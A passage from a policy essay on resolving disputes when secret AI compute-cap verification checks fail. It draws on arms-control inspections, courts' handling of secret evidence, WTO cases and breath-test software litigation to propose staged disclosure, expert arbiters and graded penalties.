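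| More samples | Whether any of ten further replays failed | 1 bit |
| Suspect record | The hash of the earliest suspect record out of 2,880 | 11.5 bits |
| Referee | Whether the developer's computer, the inspector's or neither was wrong | 1.6 bits |

The total is about 21 bits, enough to leak a short secret but not the weights. The sides could also limit how many investigations a year go past the diagnosis, so that the inspector gains little by provoking failed verdicts.

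With such a limit, the investigations add little to what routine checks might already reveal. In the hypothetical example with 0.1% violations, about six of the 1,000 checks fail. Even if all six went through every stage, the investigations would reveal at most about 115 additional bits, compared with up to 2,000 for the verdicts. Far more is revealed if a failure is still unexplained after the last stage and people have to read the evidence.

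Before that, the developer can choose to show some of it. In Rowstron's design, the owner of the files keeps the signed log of the audit in an "evidence locker" and opens it only when strictly necessary. An honest developer could use such a log to clear itself, but it would give up some secrecy.

### The attribution problem

Even a careful investigation may find that a record is wrong without finding out why. Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem* in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. A hash that doesn't match looks the same whether the cause was cheating, a stray particle or faulty software. If a cheater can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection deters much less. But if the inspector treats every fault as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya compares this danger to the overconfident intelligence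 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

He wants the sides to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on a procedure of increasing disclosure that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". He leaves the details open and asks readers for ideas.

The sides have to agree on the stages beforehand because, once a check has failed, each will judge every proposed step by whom it helps. A developer that knows its logs are false would object to the test that would expose them, and an inspector would ask for whatever reveals the most. The developer could also keep negotiating until it had finished the forbidden model, so each stage needs a deadline long enough to allow for replays that take weeks.

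A developer that blames a hardware fault is more believable if it reported the fault before it was accused. The agreement could require developers to log suspected hardware faults as they happen, before anyone knows which records the program will sample, and to keep the faulty chips so that both sides can test them. A cheating developer might log hundreds of invented faults, but its log would look odd compared with other developers' logs. In Google's run, confirmed faults amounted to about 0.015% of training steps.

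Requiring every investigation to end in either "error" or "malice" seems too strict, because some transient faults leave nothing to examine. The procedure could allow a third finding, "unexplained", but limit how often a developer can use it. Suppose testing shows that 0.5% of honest checks end this way. An honest developer with 100 checks a year would have about a 1.4% chance of three or more unexplained fails in that year. The agreement could treat the third as a breach whatever the cause, or as grounds for a much closer inspection. A developer who had broken the cap would probably fail its next checks as well and reach this limit quickly.

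That calculation assumes faults are independent, but Meta's experience suggests otherwise, since seven servers caused all 37 interruptions. One bad machine could use up an honest developer's allowance within weeks. It would be fairer to count all fails from one confirmed faulty machine as a single event, provided the developer removes the machine and hands it over for testing.

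## Who decides a dispute when the evidence must stay secret?

If the reruns and the staged disclosure turn up no innocent explanation for a "fail", and the developer still denies breaking the cap, somebody has to decide whether to treat the case as a violation. The developer can read its own logs, but the inspector has only the verdict and a few bits from the investigation, so the inspector has to rely on somebody else's reading of the evidence. This reverses most disputes over secret evidence, in which a government knows something that the accused may not see.

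### Managed access to a suspected site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection*. The inspection can cover any facility on the other member's territory, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, calls challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the convention.

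Under the rules published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and within 108 hours it must let the inspectors in. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state.

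Inside the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called *managed access*. The accused state may cover equipment, log off its computers, or have the inspectors pick a random sample of buildings to inspect. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, which is in effect an information barrier. But for everything it hides, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't breaking the convention.

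That last duty would suit AI checks well. A developer that won't let anyone read its training code would have to offer something else, such as another agreed program, electricity records or interviews with staff. Just as inspectors watch the gates for departing vehicles, they could hash all the logs and drives on the first day so that nobody can alter records unnoticed while the two sides negotiate.

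Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or out of scope. The two states involved can't vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI treaty, drafted at MIRI, that borrows from this convention but reverses the default. An inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres, which may be necessary to get them to sign. Once an inspection is approved, the accused state has only 24 hours to grant access.

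No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has never been used to settle a real accusation. One likely reason is that the accuser would be embarrassed if the search found nothing.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA can ask for a *special inspection* when routine inspections and a state's explanations don't give it enough information. In 1992 North Korea declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made. Scher and colleagues cite the case as an example of how the IAEA benefits from members' intelligence.

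In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both sites. North Korea answered that they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The United States let the IAEA's governing board see the photographs in a closed session, and the board demanded access within a month. North Korea announced instead that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board declared it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. A deal in 1994 froze the known reactors and put off the questions about past nuclear activity, and the special inspection never took place.

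Under the IAEA's standard agreements, the agency's board can rule against a state if the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, so the board didn't have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium. An AI treaty could use the same standard after a fail verdict, with the finding worded as "the inspector is unable to confirm that the developer kept to the cap". That would prevent a developer from winning simply by withholding evidence. But as the North Korean case shows, a ruling against a state doesn't guarantee inspectors access to the site.

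### Joint commissions and inspection quotas

American and Russian arms treaties have mostly sent disputes to a joint commission, where officials from both sides meet in private. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting clarification as the mildest response to an ambiguous finding. They quote a 1985 study in which Krass says such commissions should consist of highly qualified experts and handle misunderstandings promptly and objectively. A commission can clear up a misunderstanding, but it has no judge to rule against a party that denies everything.

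Such a dispute arose under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, but withheld details to protect its intelligence sources. The treaty's commission discussed the matter in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a canister and said the missile's range was 480 km. The Americans stayed away, arguing that a canister on display can't show how far a missile flies. The United States left the treaty that August.

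A quota on inspections limits how often either side has to go through such a dispute, but the sides may fail to agree on the number. In the 1963 test-ban talks, they were divided between three inspections and seven. According to War on the Rocks, they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so settling on five might not have saved the ban.

For AI checks, the two sides could estimate a suitable quota from tests. Suppose the 1,000 checks in the earlier example are spread over a year, and 0.1% of them involve violations. On average, five honest cases fail, and reruns clear nine out of ten of these, leaving 0.5. The program also catches 0.9 real violations, so there are 1.4 unexplained fails a year. If these occur independently, three intrusive investigations would be enough in about 95% of years. Scher and colleagues allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in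 each country, but those inspections would also have to look for hidden data centres.

A developer who plans to cheat could use up a small quota of investigations by causing false alarms early in the year. The agreement could therefore exempt investigations prompted by missing records or a refusal to cooperate.

### Secret evidence in court

A judge can read secret evidence in private. The main argument for this is that a party can otherwise withhold evidence without an independent check on its claim of secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three engineers killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained military secrets, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report even from the judge. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

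In a British *closed material procedure*, the judge relies on secret government evidence that the other party never sees. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the evidence and argues on that party's behalf. After reading it, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with the party, so can't freely ask whether there is an innocent explanation. Many special advocates have called the procedure inherently unfair. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Kerr argued that a judge who sees everything isn't necessarily better placed to reach a fair result, because evidence that nobody can challenge may mislead.

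In 2009 the House of Lords considered the case of a man known as AF, whom the government had put under a control order because it suspected him of links to terrorism. The Lords ruled that the government had to tell him enough about the allegations to let him instruct his advocate. The Home Secretary revoked the order rather than disclose more.

After a failed compute check, the inspector is the excluded party and would need the special advocate, who would read the logs and argue that they show a violation. An American developer wouldn't accept a Chinese official in this role, and China wouldn't trust someone with an American security clearance, so the advocate would have to come from a third country. If the inspector's case also relies on its own intelligence, such as an informant's report, the developer is in AF's position and should at least learn the substance of the allegation.

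Courts have also had to judge secret software. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court decided whether prosecutors could rely on the Alcotest, a machine that measures alcohol in drivers' breath. Its manufacturer, Draeger, treated the source code as a trade secret but eventually let two firms, one working for the defendants and one for Draeger, examine it under agreed terms.

The defendants' firm reported that the code fell short of industry standards and gave later readings more weight when averaging a series. The review also found a *buffer overflow*, a bug in which a program writes data beyond the memory reserved for it. This bug could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court still found the machine generally reliable, but ordered corrections.

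This case is probably the closest precedent for a dispute over a verification program. The experts found a real bug without making the code public, but they disagreed about how much the code's faults mattered, so the court still had to decide.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles disputes between governments that involve companies' secrets. In the cases about subsidies for Airbus and Boeing, approved people read the most sensitive data on computers without network connections, and the published rulings leave out the confidential figures. In an earlier case about Canadian aircraft, Canada refused to hand over details of how it had financed a sale. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that when a side withholds information, a panel may conclude that the information would have hurt that side's case (an *adverse inference*), but it upheld the panel's decision not to do so in that case.

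### What the AI proposals specify

No published AI proposal seems to set out a complete procedure for ruling on secret evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that doesn't settle the matter, the executive council can call for documents and closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI chips or call for sanctions.

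The draft's article on disputes doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, how sure the council must be, or what each side may see in the closed sessions. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China can each block a ruling against themselves. The draft also gives both countries everything its technical body receives, unfiltered. If that body ever saw the secret evidence, both countries would see it too, which would defeat the purpose of an enclave that releases only a verdict.

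Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity but don't say who would choose among them. After clarification and a focused investigation, the program could release more information, or a growing circle of people could read the records, starting with the developer's own employees. The inspector could also demand a temporary shutdown of some or all of the developer's AI chips. Finally, the enforcing states could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, so that nobody can build a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers detection but not how to respond.

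Some proposals for private organisations describe appeals in more detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes audits inside AI companies in which staff can ask for corrections to a draft report and appeal against the final one. An audit can also end with the result "unable to assess". In *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for trade between AI agents, unclear cases go to a human arbiter, and cases that nobody can resolve are closed as "unverifiable". A treaty would also need to specify what happens after either result.

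### Rules for a disputed fail

With a violation rate of 0.1%, about 64% of the fails that persist through the reruns are real violations. This is enough to justify a closer look but not sanctions, because more than one in three of the accused would be innocent. The burden of proof could therefore shift in stages. The developer would first have to explain the fail and offer a way to check the explanation, but the inspector would need stronger evidence before anyone imposed a serious penalty.

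How much a refusal adds to that evidence depends on how often honest developers would also refuse:

odds of a violation after a refusal = odds before × (share of cheaters who refuse / share of honest developers who refuse).

A 64% probability of cheating means odds of about 1.8 to 1. Suppose 90% of cheaters would refuse a further run, but so would 30% of honest developers, because they fear exposing their secrets. A refusal then raises the odds of cheating to 5.3 to 1, or 84%. If the run is safe enough that only 5% of honest developers would refuse it, while 90% of cheaters still would, a refusal raises the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%. So the inspector should offer a run that reveals as little as possible before holding a refusal against the developer.

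If a further run doesn't settle the dispute, an expert may have to read the records. Each side could pick its own expert, as in the breath-test case, but the two experts might disagree. It seems better for the sides to agree on a list of experts from third countries before anyone is accused, each strike out a few names, and draw one of the rest at random. Scher and colleagues want both the accuser and the accused to approve each inspector, but without a fixed list, the accused could delay by rejecting everyone.

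The expert could work in the sealed room, without a phone or notes, and give the ruling in a form both sides have agreed on. The expert couldn't memorise five terabytes of weights but could easily remember a new training method. The agreement could bar the expert from working for other AI developers for a few years, though this wouldn't stop a spy.

A developer who loses can receive the full reasons, but an inspector who loses gets only the conclusion, perhaps with a reason from a short agreed list, such as "faulty chip" or "bug in the program". The inspector would have to trust that its special advocate argued the case properly.

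While the dispute is being decided, the developer may want to keep training. In two weeks, 30,000 H100 chips can do about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the cap. Leaving them idle for those two weeks would waste about $20 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, and the delay might hurt the developer more than the lost money. Courts that order a temporary halt often make the side that requested it promise to pay for the damage if it loses. An inspector who requests a pause could make the same promise, which would also discourage pauses meant only to slow down a competitor.

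During the pause, the developer's chips could do other declared work, such as running older models for customers. If the disputed model is already finished, the pause would have to apply to its use. Outsiders would notice a public release but would find it much harder to tell whether the developer was using the model internally.

The two sides also need a rule about what they may say in public. Announcing every fail immediately would turn false alarms into diplomatic incidents. They could agree to stay silent for 30 days, after which either may publish the signed verdict. Anyone could then use the signature to confirm that the agreed program had returned "fail", but would not learn why. The deadline would give an honest developer a reason to help find the cause quickly.

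### Would a state accept the ruling?

A government may refuse to accept a penalty if it can't show its public the evidence. The government that wants to impose the penalty has a similar problem, because it has only a one-word verdict to justify it.

Governments have imposed penalties while keeping the evidence secret. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and shared intelligence privately with its allies. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but named the chemical only in a classified report for member governments. The countries that expelled diplomats already trusted Britain, though, and the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003 gave the public good reason to doubt claims based on secret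 evidence.

States that accepted a penalty based on secret evidence are harder to find. The best example is from trade. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to put tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year over Airbus subsidies, although the public couldn't see all the figures. The European Union objected but stayed in the WTO. It was also winning its own case about Boeing. The dispute had by then lasted 15 years, and a dispute over a 90-day training run would need a much faster decision. North Korea and Russia, which had military programmes at stake, denied the accusations against them and didn't give in.

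The objection therefore seems right about heavy penalties but too pessimistic about modest ones that both sides have agreed on in advance. War on the Rocks also recommends that the parties settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. An unexplained fail could automatically lead to more frequent checks or a lower cap for the developer's next run, without any finding of guilt. Similarly, an athlete who misses three tests within 12 months breaks anti-doping rules even if nobody shows that they took a banned substance. A government could describe the extra checks or lower cap to its public as a technical precaution.

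The accused state can also publish some of the evidence itself, which defendants in closed proceedings cannot do. Anyone could then use the commitments to check that the published records are the originals. The state could still publish only the records that help its case, so publication would be more convincing if the expert chose them.

None of this would do much against a state that had deliberately trained a forbidden model and considered it worth the penalty. The other side would then probably leave the agreement, as the United States did over the Russian missile.
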